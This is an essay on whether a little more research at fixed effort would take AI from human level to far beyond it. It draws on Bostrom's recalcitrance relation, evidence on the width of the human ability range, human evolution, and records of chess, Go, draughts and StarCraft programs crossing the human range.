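# Whether a small further amount of research would take AI from human level to far beyond it

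## What the claim says and what "fixed research effort" means

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that once a machine can think as well as people, a little more research would take it far beyond them. They expect this even if research effort stays the same from year to year and AI systems do none of the research themselves. If they are right, people could live with AI of about their own ability for only a year or two. Otherwise, unless something else speeds up progress, that period could last for decades, and firms, schools and legislatures would have that long to get used to such machines.

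One well-known picture behind the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who places the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on a line representing intelligence. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates this picture from a further inference that people sometimes draw, that getting from one to the other also takes little development effort, so AI progress around the human level will seem very fast. That inference needs its own argument, because moving between two nearby points on a scale of ability can still take a lot of effort.

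### Where the gap begins and ends

Human-level AI means a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets "artificial general intelligence" at the same level. It adds that the first such system would already beat people at many tasks, since current models do so and lack only generality. Best-human level means performing as well as the best person. "Superhuman" means better than the best individual, and the term applies to a particular task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

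Superintelligence is a much higher bar. It means a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on nearly all tasks. As an example of such a group, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matches human experts across the board but does not exceed them falls somewhere in between.

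So the claim can be about at least two distances, and writers do not all mean the same one. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* is about the distance from a normal person to Einstein, which lies within the human range. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and a later one for superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is ahead of the best human by twice the distance between the median professional and the best human. Someone could reasonably think that the distance to Einstein is short and the distance from there to superintelligence very long, or the reverse.

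Forecasts in this field depend heavily on definitions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and people checked, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year difference comes from deployment, because automating all labour takes more than having a machine that could do it. Both figures are also arrival dates, not estimates of the gap between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Still, they show why it matters to check that two people have the same start and end in mind before comparing their answers.

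### Bostrom's relation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains optimization power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the relation as dI/dt = O/R and fairly complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities. Without units, the relation is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it helps distinguish how hard the field is working from how much effort each gain takes, which people tend to confuse.

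Under fixed research effort the power is a constant, P. Let R(I) be the effort that one more point of ability costs when the system stands at level I. Then dI/dt = P/R(I), and each small gain dI takes a time of R(I) dI / P. Adding up these times from the start of the gap to its end gives

T = (1/P) × ∫ R(I) dI

with the integral running from the lower level to the upper one. In words: the time equals the total research bill for the gap, divided by what the field pays each year.

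Suppose that on an arbitrary scale the median person scores 100, the best person 150 and a large group of experts 200. Suppose also that one research team works on AI, so that P is one team-year per year. If every point takes 0.05 team-years of research, going from 100 to 200 takes 5 team-years, or 5 years. If the first point takes 0.05 team-years but the research needed per point doubles every 25 points, it takes 0.05 × (25/ln 2) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 27 team-years, or about 27 years.

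| Cost per point, starting from 0.05 team-years | Years from 100 to 150 | Years from 150 to 200 | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Doubles every 25 points | 5.4 | 21.6 | 27 |
| Halves every 25 points | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Every row starts with the same research effort per point, so you could not tell which row applies from the rate of improvement at 100 alone. When the effort per point keeps doubling, the last 25 points take more than half of the 27 years. The choice of end point then matters a great deal. If 100 is the median professional, AI Futures Project's ratio would put superintelligence at 250. Reaching that takes 7.5 years if the effort per point stays constant and about 114 years if it keeps doubling.

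The claim is therefore about recalcitrance (the research effort needed for each further gain in ability) just above human level, and about how far above that level it stays low. Fast progress up to human level is some evidence for the claim, but only if there is no reason to expect recalcitrance to change near that level.

There are reasons to expect a bend in either direction. Bostrom thinks that the recalcitrance of AI algorithms is hard to judge and could be very low, for instance if everything is ready except a single key insight. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* replied that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project. Its rarity elsewhere seems to me a reason to give it low odds, but not to rule it out.

 

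In ordinary experience, though, easy discoveries come first. Benthall supposes that a system collects the "low hanging fruit" and must then search longer for each further improvement, so recalcitrance rises with intelligence. He also writes that Bostrom does not mention this possibility, but that is too strong. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom expects steeply diminishing returns from better diet and public health, and eventually from emulated brains too. Genewein and colleagues list "research gets harder" among the frictions that might slow progress beyond human level. They add that abler AI could offset this by making research more efficient, but that offset is absent when research effort is fixed.

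Benthall goes further and looks for hard limits. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and models it as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of data. In this model, a system can improve its accuracy, its speed, its starting beliefs or its data. Its accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect update, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to revise its starting beliefs without data, and it can't gather data without interacting with the outside world. This counts against a machine that improves itself in isolation. It matters much less for the present claim, in which human researchers keep supplying data and ideas from outside. The model also doesn't place the limits near human level, and limits far above that level would not change how much research the next few points require.

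### Two meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed research effort" can mean a constant flow of research, with the same amount of skilled labour and the same computing power for experiments every year. Knowledge still accumulates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a strict version in which humanity already has an AI that codes as well as the best human programmers, but may not use it to speed up research. The number of researchers and the stock of hardware stay the same, and nobody may train a system with more computation than the existing one used. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the researchers to run into diminishing returns over time.

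Past progress in AI came from rapidly growing effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the past decade. Anyone who expects the same pace of progress from a fixed effort is probably assuming too much.

The size of the error depends on whether progress scales with effort as the relation implies, so that doubling P halves the time. *Superintelligence 6* checked this against renewable energy. Public funding in rich countries jumped around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of the technology's progress continued along nearly straight lines. The check covered only one technology and relied on a quick look at some graphs. If AI research behaved the same way, though, holding effort constant would slow it less than the formula suggests.

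Under the other meaning, developers gain no new insights and only add computing power, running their existing methods on more or faster chips. The result then depends on how ability rises with computing power under a given method, and on any one-off gain from idle hardware or unread text that a new system could exploit at once. Genewein and colleagues note that if more computing power simply meant more intelligence, scaling alone might be enough to reach superintelligence. They also note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that running more copies of a system does not make any one copy smarter.

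Either version of the claim could be true without the other. If new algorithms are easy to find but extra chips add little to old ones, a constant flow of research would take AI far beyond human level, while more computing power alone would not. The reverse could also happen if new ideas become scarce just as hardware becomes plentiful.

Both versions leave out the feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own work mainly drives its further improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the loop with computing power held constant. Research effort is not fixed in that simulation, because better software supplies more cognitive labour. Benthall writes the power as αI + β,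 where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially when α is positive and linearly when α is zero. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, long-run growth is linear with the loop, and without it intelligence grows roughly as the square root of time. Bostrom's case for a fast transition relies on growing power as well as falling recalcitrance, but the claim examined here keeps only the recalcitrance. It assumes fixed research effort in order to isolate one cause. It is not a forecast, since AI systems already help with AI research to some degree.

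### The unit in which the gap is small

"A little more research" can be measured in calendar years or in human-only years. Calendar years are what a government or a worker would care about, but they depend on the size of the field and any help from AI as well as the size of the gap. Human-only years are the time a step would take if human researchers alone did the work at a stated pace. The two measures can differ greatly. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast about one calendar year from their superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming that improvements in AI speed up further research, although their median for the last step alone was 95 human-only years. The one-year forecast therefore doesn't show that the gap is small. They say that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and a revised model replaced it in December 2025.

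The remaining unit is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the old performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its recent growth by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in spending, and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and regard that figure as conservative.

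With those growth factors, the time needed to close a gap depends on what is held fixed. Suppose a gap requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 11.25 times a year, closing the gap takes just under 3 years. If spending on chips stops growing but the chips still improve, the yearly factor drops to 4.5 and the gap takes about 4.6 years. If the hardware is frozen as well, only the factor of 3 from algorithms is left, and the gap takes 6.3 years. Even that is probably too short, because the algorithmic gains came from a decade in which researchers, funding and computing power for experiments were all growing.

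Effective compute also has to be converted into ability to show how far past people a system would get. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that each tenfold increase is worth a little over one standard deviation of human skill within a profession, plus some gain in speed and number of copies, with "huge error bars". Another weakness is that the unit measures a new idea by the amount of extra computing power that would have done the same job, and for some ideas there may be no such amount. If the old method could never reach a given performance at any scale, the gap is infinite in effective compute, even if the new method took only a few years of research to find.

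## How wide the range of human ability is

The research needed to take AI from the median person's level to the best person's depends partly on how far apart those levels are. An everyday scale of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) instead draws them close together, on anatomical grounds, near the left-hand end of a line that extends far to the right. A mouse and a chimpanzee are also near the left-hand end.

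His premise is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them. He infers that the distance between them is tiny "in the space of brain designs", far smaller than the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, uses hypothetical dates to illustrate the further inference that AI would cross the human range very fast. If AI matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

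Humans do share the same brain parts, but mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so comparing lists of parts would place mice next to Einstein too. There is also no unit for measuring the distance between brain designs. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for planet-sized computers, which he concedes he got from science fiction, so the two disagreed about how far the scale should extend beyond Einstein.

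### The spread in performance

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, starts instead from what people can do. The AI Impacts page on the human range cites William Shockley, who found in a 1957 study of scientific laboratories that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers reputedly differ tenfold as well, though people dispute that figure. These comparisons include only people good enough to be in the field, so the spread across the whole population should be wider.

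AI Impacts takes such multipliers to suggest that the distance from mediocre to genius is many times larger than everything below mediocre, but the data can't support that conclusion. A student can score zero on the Putnam and still know a lot of mathematics, because the competition has no easy questions. Ratios of output can also exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose that research takes eight skills, such as picking a problem and spotting errors, and that output is the product of how well a person does each. Someone a third better at every skill would produce (4/3)⁸, or about ten times, as much. AI Impacts says it is unclear how far the multipliers reflect general ability rather than training, non-cognitive skills or a mixture of unrelated skills.

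Physical traits also vary a lot. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that a wide range is normal. The evidence does seem weak, because small defects may not matter equally in legs and brains.

Practice accounts for part of the spread. Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that people in the debate confuse competence, which is what someone can do now, with the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, a chess champion, has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played at all, so a game between them would reveal little about how well either can learn. Barnett hypothesizes that people with equal background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, which he says is testable, but he reports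 no test.

The distinction matters for machines because they can become very good at a task despite learning slowly. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the standard of Lee Sedol, a leading professional who had played perhaps 50,000. That is about 2,000 times as much practice. If most of the human range on a task comes from practice, a developer could cross it by paying for more training, without finding a better design, though the computing power and data might be expensive.

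### Broken machines and better designs

Grace's main objection, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), does not depend on how wide the range is. Grace accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this makes the better ones easy to build, because the smartest people's brains could be "better instantiations of the same design" rather than better designs.

She imagines someone building a first car beside a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The builder would be wrong to conclude that the home-made car, once it reaches two miles an hour, will soon match the fastest of them. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon of repairs, because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. The home-made car might need two centuries of further invention. Likewise, an AI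 that performs as badly as an impaired person does not have a genius's design with a fault to repair, so it might need much more research to reach that level.

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect variation of this kind. New mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and many of those that affect the brain do harm. Natural selection removes harmful mutations only gradually, so the population settles at a balance where they disappear about as fast as they arrive. Each person carries a different load of them, so some people's brains work less well than others'. How much ability varies then depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the damage done by an average mutation, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. The fact that people with such similar brains differ in intelligence is therefore poor evidence about how hard that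 would be.

Grace says the argument would fail if the damage from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement, or if the variation had other sources. If some people were cleverer because a new and better brain architecture was spreading through the population, that would suggest that better architectures are not too hard to find. If they were cleverer because their brains used more energy, that would suggest that scaling up a mind makes it more capable. She claims only that harmful mutations could plausibly produce the variation on their own, and that this limits what anyone can infer until biologists know more about the causes.

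Damage may not explain the whole range of human ability. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general faults, such as less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Such faults fit the broad correlation between cognitive abilities that IQ tests detect, but they don't easily explain why someone might draw superbly and be ordinary at everything else. Damage to one brain region doesn't obviously explain this either, because drawing probably has no region of its own. Even so, an unexplained talent for drawing isn't evidence that a talented machine would be easy to design.

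A reader raised a better objection with Grace, that computers might quickly become better implementations of the design they already have. She replied that the leading AI system is by definition the best anyone has built, and that after so much effort it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Her reply was more convincing in 2015 than it is now. Developers of neural networks train small and large versions of the same design, and the large ones perform much better. A weak model can therefore be a poor implementation of a good design, but fixing it takes more computing power and data, whereas the mechanic in Grace's car analogy needed only an afternoon.

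### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive, but it conflicts with the historical record, in which programs took decades to cross the human range in games such as chess. He doubts that mutations are enough to resolve the conflict. They may explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein. So he considers other explanations, each of which leads to a different expectation about AI.

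One explanation is that the brain did not evolve for tasks like chess. Alexander compares it to a powerful gaming computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. To do her homework, the child builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which manages a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be running chess in this roundabout way, while a master uses some of the brain's real power. If this explanation is right, AI should take a long time to cross the human range in chess or mental arithmetic, where the worst people are close to the worst possible. It should take much less time in seeing and moving, where everyone uses parts of the brain that evolved for the job. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample, since it depends on seeing and moving, yet self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers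 and the best when he wrote.

Another possibility is that the machines were never uniformly at human level. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person but coped worse with ice or animals on the road, so its average performance fell within the human range. Current systems are still uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts AI above human experts on a set of graduate-level science questions and robots below ordinary people at household tasks. On the science questions, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), models went from barely better than guessing to better than PhD-level experts in 18 months. If ability is this uneven, how long AI stays around human level depends on its weakest necessary skills. By the time the last of these reaches the human median, many of the others will be far above the best person. The remaining distance to superhuman performance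 would then be short for most skills and unknown for the weakest.

Alexander was puzzled that "far above on some things, far below on others" so often averaged out within the human range. One of his readers suggested a selection effect. People hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance, so most published comparisons are close. Nobody organises a contest at compiling spreadsheets or at political glad-handing, because the result is obvious. If this is right, the examples make the human range look wider than it would in a fair sample of tasks.

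Finally, Alexander suggests that Hofstadter's picture is correct and human ability spans a huge range, because humans are so far above every other animal. On an invented scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutations can then leave a person far below Einstein but still well above a chimpanzee. If AI took 5 years to reach 20 and kept gaining 4 points a year, it would take another 20 years to match the average person and 25 more to match Einstein.

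Real measurements don't settle whether the scale looks like that. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 times against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander also notes that brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and says that this difference is about the same as the one between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. This is only roughly true, and only for large chimpanzees, because the men's brains differ by up to 450 cubic centimetres, while his figure of 275 to 500 for chimpanzees is 550 to 775 below the smallest man's. Brain volume is also a poor guide to ability among people, since its correlation with IQ is around 0.3 and it therefore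 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

A wide human range does not guarantee that the range above it will be hard to cross. If the human range is that wide, evolution covered an enormous distance between the chimpanzee and Einstein in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI progress as he knew it did not look like this, since each better chess engine took a lot of work.

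### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky relies more on the speed of human evolution than on the similarity between people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he observes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments but hardly any new gross anatomy. He puts the difference in size at about fourfold, though Alexander's volumes imply closer to threefold. Yet humans can do things far beyond chimpanzees, such as landing on the Moon. If a small number of changes to a brain made that much difference, further changes might add a lot more.

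He thinks better algorithms produced most of the gain. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a person, evolution would probably have done it sooner. The same history is also evidence against the idea that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because a fourfold increase was enough here.

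A result from population genetics supports him. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. A few hundred thousand generations separate people from chimpanzees. If the number is 300,000, about 340 changes could have spread one after another at the higher advantage, but only 34 at the lower. Independent changes can spread at the same time, but a change that works only in the presence of an earlier one has to wait for it. If each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the one before, its evolution would have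 slowed almost to a stop.

In the terms of Bostrom's relation, natural selection supplied the optimization power. If selection for intelligence had been equally strong throughout, the time each step took would measure recalcitrance. The early hominid *Australopithecus* preceded *Homo erectus* by about 3.2 million years, and *Homo sapiens* followed after another 1.8 million, so recalcitrance doesn't seem to have risen steeply. But these fossils are arbitrary markers, as Yudkowsky says, and the selection pressure was almost certainly not constant. As hominids did more with their brains, competition between them depended more on intelligence. Some of the speed must therefore have come from greater optimization power, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much. Fitness is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. If everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in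 ability could have led to many more offspring.

Applying this to AI requires two further assumptions. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the first stage and under two million on the second. He grants that engineers' effort could be distributed differently across the stages than evolution's was, but regards that as an unsupported complication. The possibility does not seem so far-fetched, because engineers built machines that excel at arithmetic long before they built any that could walk, while evolution produced walking first.

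The other assumption is that the trend continues past the human level. Yudkowsky sees no reason why difficulty should rise sharply just above that level. Fossils hint that something did change there, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and selection has apparently not favoured bigger brains in recent evolutionary history. The width of the birth canal could explain a limit, but some people have large heads and healthy mothers. The fossils are also consistent with two other explanations. Extra brain tissue may have stopped adding much intelligence, which would count against the claim, or extra intelligence may have stopped leading to more children, which would be irrelevant to it.

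### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the comparison for another reason, in a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring in the life they lead, which overlaps only a little with being good at technology, science or accumulating culture. So there may well have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but that evolution did not select for millions of years because they brought no immediate advantage. When circumstances changed and these abilities became useful, progress was fast. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find the simple changes as they go, and progress in usefulness should be smoother.

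A commenter under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very quickly. The progress looks sudden when measured by algebra alone, but only because the student had been working on physics until then.

In reply, Christiano accepts that simple changes can bring large gains, as the claim about a small amount of further research requires, but he denies that developers will reach human level with many such changes still unused. Ngo is less sure. He gives only a 30% chance that people continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, and recalls that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about an early type. If researchers are overlooking a similarly useful approach now, an improvement that takes little research could come when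 AI is just above human level, just below it, or nowhere near it.

Culture complicates the comparison, because much of what people can do and chimpanzees can't is learned from other people. Ngo cites work suggesting that the usefulness of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, which is 10 steps at 90% and 20 at 95%. Slightly better brains could therefore produce a far richer culture. A commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group keeps might still grow gradually as copying improves.

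AI has already had much of the benefit of human culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how each generation of animals learns a great deal over its lifetime and loses nearly all of it at death. Human culture stopped much of that loss. Language models train on what people have written down, so they already have this gain, and developers can't get it a second time. Yudkowsky answers this objection by suggesting that people may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills from one another. He may be right, but the further gain could still be much smaller than the first. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* also warns against inferring the cause of the human take-off from the traits people have today. Chihuahuas are now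 more loyal than wolves, for example, but that doesn't mean loyalty drove their evolution.

### Similar designs and expensive discoveries

The amount of research needed to get from one design to a similar one depends on whether each step improves performance by itself. Suppose that a better AI design differs from the current one in 40 yes-or-no choices. If every correct choice improves performance a little, researchers can test them one at a time and need about 40 experiments. If performance improves only when all 40 are right, blind trial could take 2⁴⁰ experiments, or about a trillion. The old and new designs are equally similar in both cases. Yudkowsky's point about Einstein and the village idiot concerns only the number of differences, so the research needed could still be anywhere between these extremes.

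The chimpanzee comparison is better evidence. Natural selection has no foresight, and nearly every step has to be useful when it occurs, so its success shows that a path of small, separately useful improvements led up to the human brain. This makes a hard ceiling exactly at the human level less likely, since there is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped at the best possible design. But natural selection also involved an enormous number of trials. If the 300,000 generations averaged only 10,000 individuals, it tested 3 billion brains, each for a whole lifetime. Researchers choose their experiments far more intelligently, but with fixed research effort they can do only a limited number of large training runs a year, and we can't work out from biology how many lifetimes each run is equivalent to.

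## How long machines took to go from weak to superhuman on particular tasks

Machines have already overtaken people at some tasks, and the dates when they did so test the claim more directly than biology does. Progress on each task can be divided into three intervals: from a weak performer to a typical one, from a typical performer to the best person, and from the best person to a clear lead. In a game, it is reasonable to call a machine's lead clear when it can expect to score 90% of the points against the best human player. The claim about human-level AI concerns the second and third intervals, because it starts from the median person.

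| Task | Weak to typical | Typical to best | Best to a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11 years (1957–1968) | 38 years (1968–2006) | about 2 years (2006–2008) |
| Go | no separate date | over 30 years from weak to best (before 1987 to 2017) | about 5 months (2017) |
| English draughts | no separate date | about 38 years from weak to best (1956–1994) | perfect play only draws |
| StarCraft | no separate date | about 20 years from weak to high professional level (1998–2018) | not shown |
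| Naming photographs (ImageNet) | over 14 years from the first systems (1998–2012) | 3 years from untrained to trained person (2012–2015) | little room on the scale |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | no date | about 20 years from just below specialists to level with them (1996–2016) | not shown |
| Contest mathematics problems (MATH) | no date | about 2 years from doctoral student to Olympiad medallist (2022–2024) | little room on the scale |
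| Speeding up AI training code | no date | passed a skilled person between May 2025 and April 2026 | 13 times a skilled person's speed-up, but no figure for the best person |
| Persuasion | no date | no date | ahead of debate champions by June 2026 |

### Chess

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings. A player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. That is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

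Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The paper puts a beginner's rating at about 800, an average player's at 1500 and a professional's at 2200. It counts from 1957, when the first complete chess program had a rating of around 800 according to a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 as early as 1950. The count ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), passing the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Mac Hack VI, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a rating of 1529 at the end of 1968, close to the average for American tournament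 players. Programs therefore took 11 years to go from beginner to average player and 38 more to pass the best.

A less reliable end date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½, because one match is a poor measure of strength and Deep Blue was a special machine that examined 200 million positions a second. The best program SSDF tested on ordinary computers was rated only 2418 that year. Three matches between champions and commercially available programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, and a year later the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match 4–2. Machines therefore spent about nine years near the level of the world champion.

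Chess programs then quickly took a clear lead over the best human players. The top SSDF rating rose from 2607 in 2000 to 2800 in 2004, 2902 in 2006 and 3238 by 2008. A program with that last rating would be expected to score 90% against Kasparov at his peak. Part of the 303-point gain from 2007 to 2008 came from testing on a faster computer, with four processor cores instead of one and twice the clock speed. AI Impacts estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating, so this eightfold increase would explain 90 to 180 of the points gained. The rest would have come from better software.

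Progress slowed after that. The top rating was 3221 in 2012, slightly lower than in 2008, then rose to 3366 in 2016 and 3573 in 2020. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists a program called Lc0 at 3610, the first above 3600, though after only 297 games. The leading program gained about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006 but about 25 a year between 2008 and 2023, so progress did not speed up after programs passed the best human.

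Whether that counts as "far beyond" people depends on the bar. If a professional is rated 2200 and Kasparov 2851, AI Futures Project's bar for superintelligence would be a rating of 4153, which is 1,302 points above Kasparov, or twice the gap between him and the professional. Seventeen years after overtaking Kasparov's rating, the programs had gained 759 of those points, or 58%. Applying that bar to a single game is only an illustration. Elo ratings may also understate the later gains, because very strong programs often draw with each other however much they improve.

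Ratings this high are also extrapolations. SSDF calibrated its list against human players in 2000 and has since relied on games between programs. Other lists have their own zero points. CCRL (2026), another group that tests chess programs, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103, but in a variant with shuffled starting positions, so comparing this with Kasparov's 2851 would be meaningless. Handicap games give a rough comparison with people. In 2008 Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, narrowly beat Rybka when he had an extra pawn and the first move. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon had an extra knight and beat Komodo, a program far better than any human, 5–1.

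### Go

Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from beginner level to beyond the best players. The first program dates from 1968, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers that programs played better than beginners by 1987. They surpassed the best human players in 2017. The early evidence is poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace gives no date for when programs reached the level of an average player.

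AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating the European Go champion, Fan Hui, to beating the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. It beat Fan 5–0 in October 2015. In January 2016, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was quite likely within reach, but still ranked Deep Blue higher in absolute performance because it had beaten the world's best chess player. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 that March and Ke 3–0 in May 2017.

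Three wins do not prove that AlphaGo was the better player, as Grace points out. But in October 2017 DeepMind announced a version, trained only by playing itself, that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, which means the October version would have won more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version could have won more than 11%. A player with only an 11% chance in each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts, so the October version was almost certainly superhuman.

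AlphaGo's rise was roughly predictable from decades of earlier work on Go programs, though it looked sudden to anyone watching only AlphaGo. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was only about a year too early. Progress then slowed for a while before AlphaGo made up the difference. A forecast based only on the slow years would have put the date too late.

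### Cases with weaker end points

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that this took about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994, but describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The start date is based on Arthur Samuel's program, which IBM showed on television in 1956 and which reportedly beat novices easily. The end date is based on the program Chinook, which drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of cancer, so it was close to the best player but not clearly better. In 2007 researchers established that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which means that no program could beat a player who made no mistakes, and that programs could improve only by getting better at exploiting the mistakes of others.

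The StarCraft figure is even less reliable. Korzekwa (2020) starts in 1998, when the computer game came out, because people who write StarCraft-playing programs thought that one could already have beaten a new player without seeing hidden information. He ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa labels this "superhuman" in his table but claims only a high professional level in his text. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, a later game, so the 20-year figure runs from beating a beginner at one game to beating a professional at another. How AlphaStar ranks against people also depends on whether the rules let a machine give commands faster than a person can.

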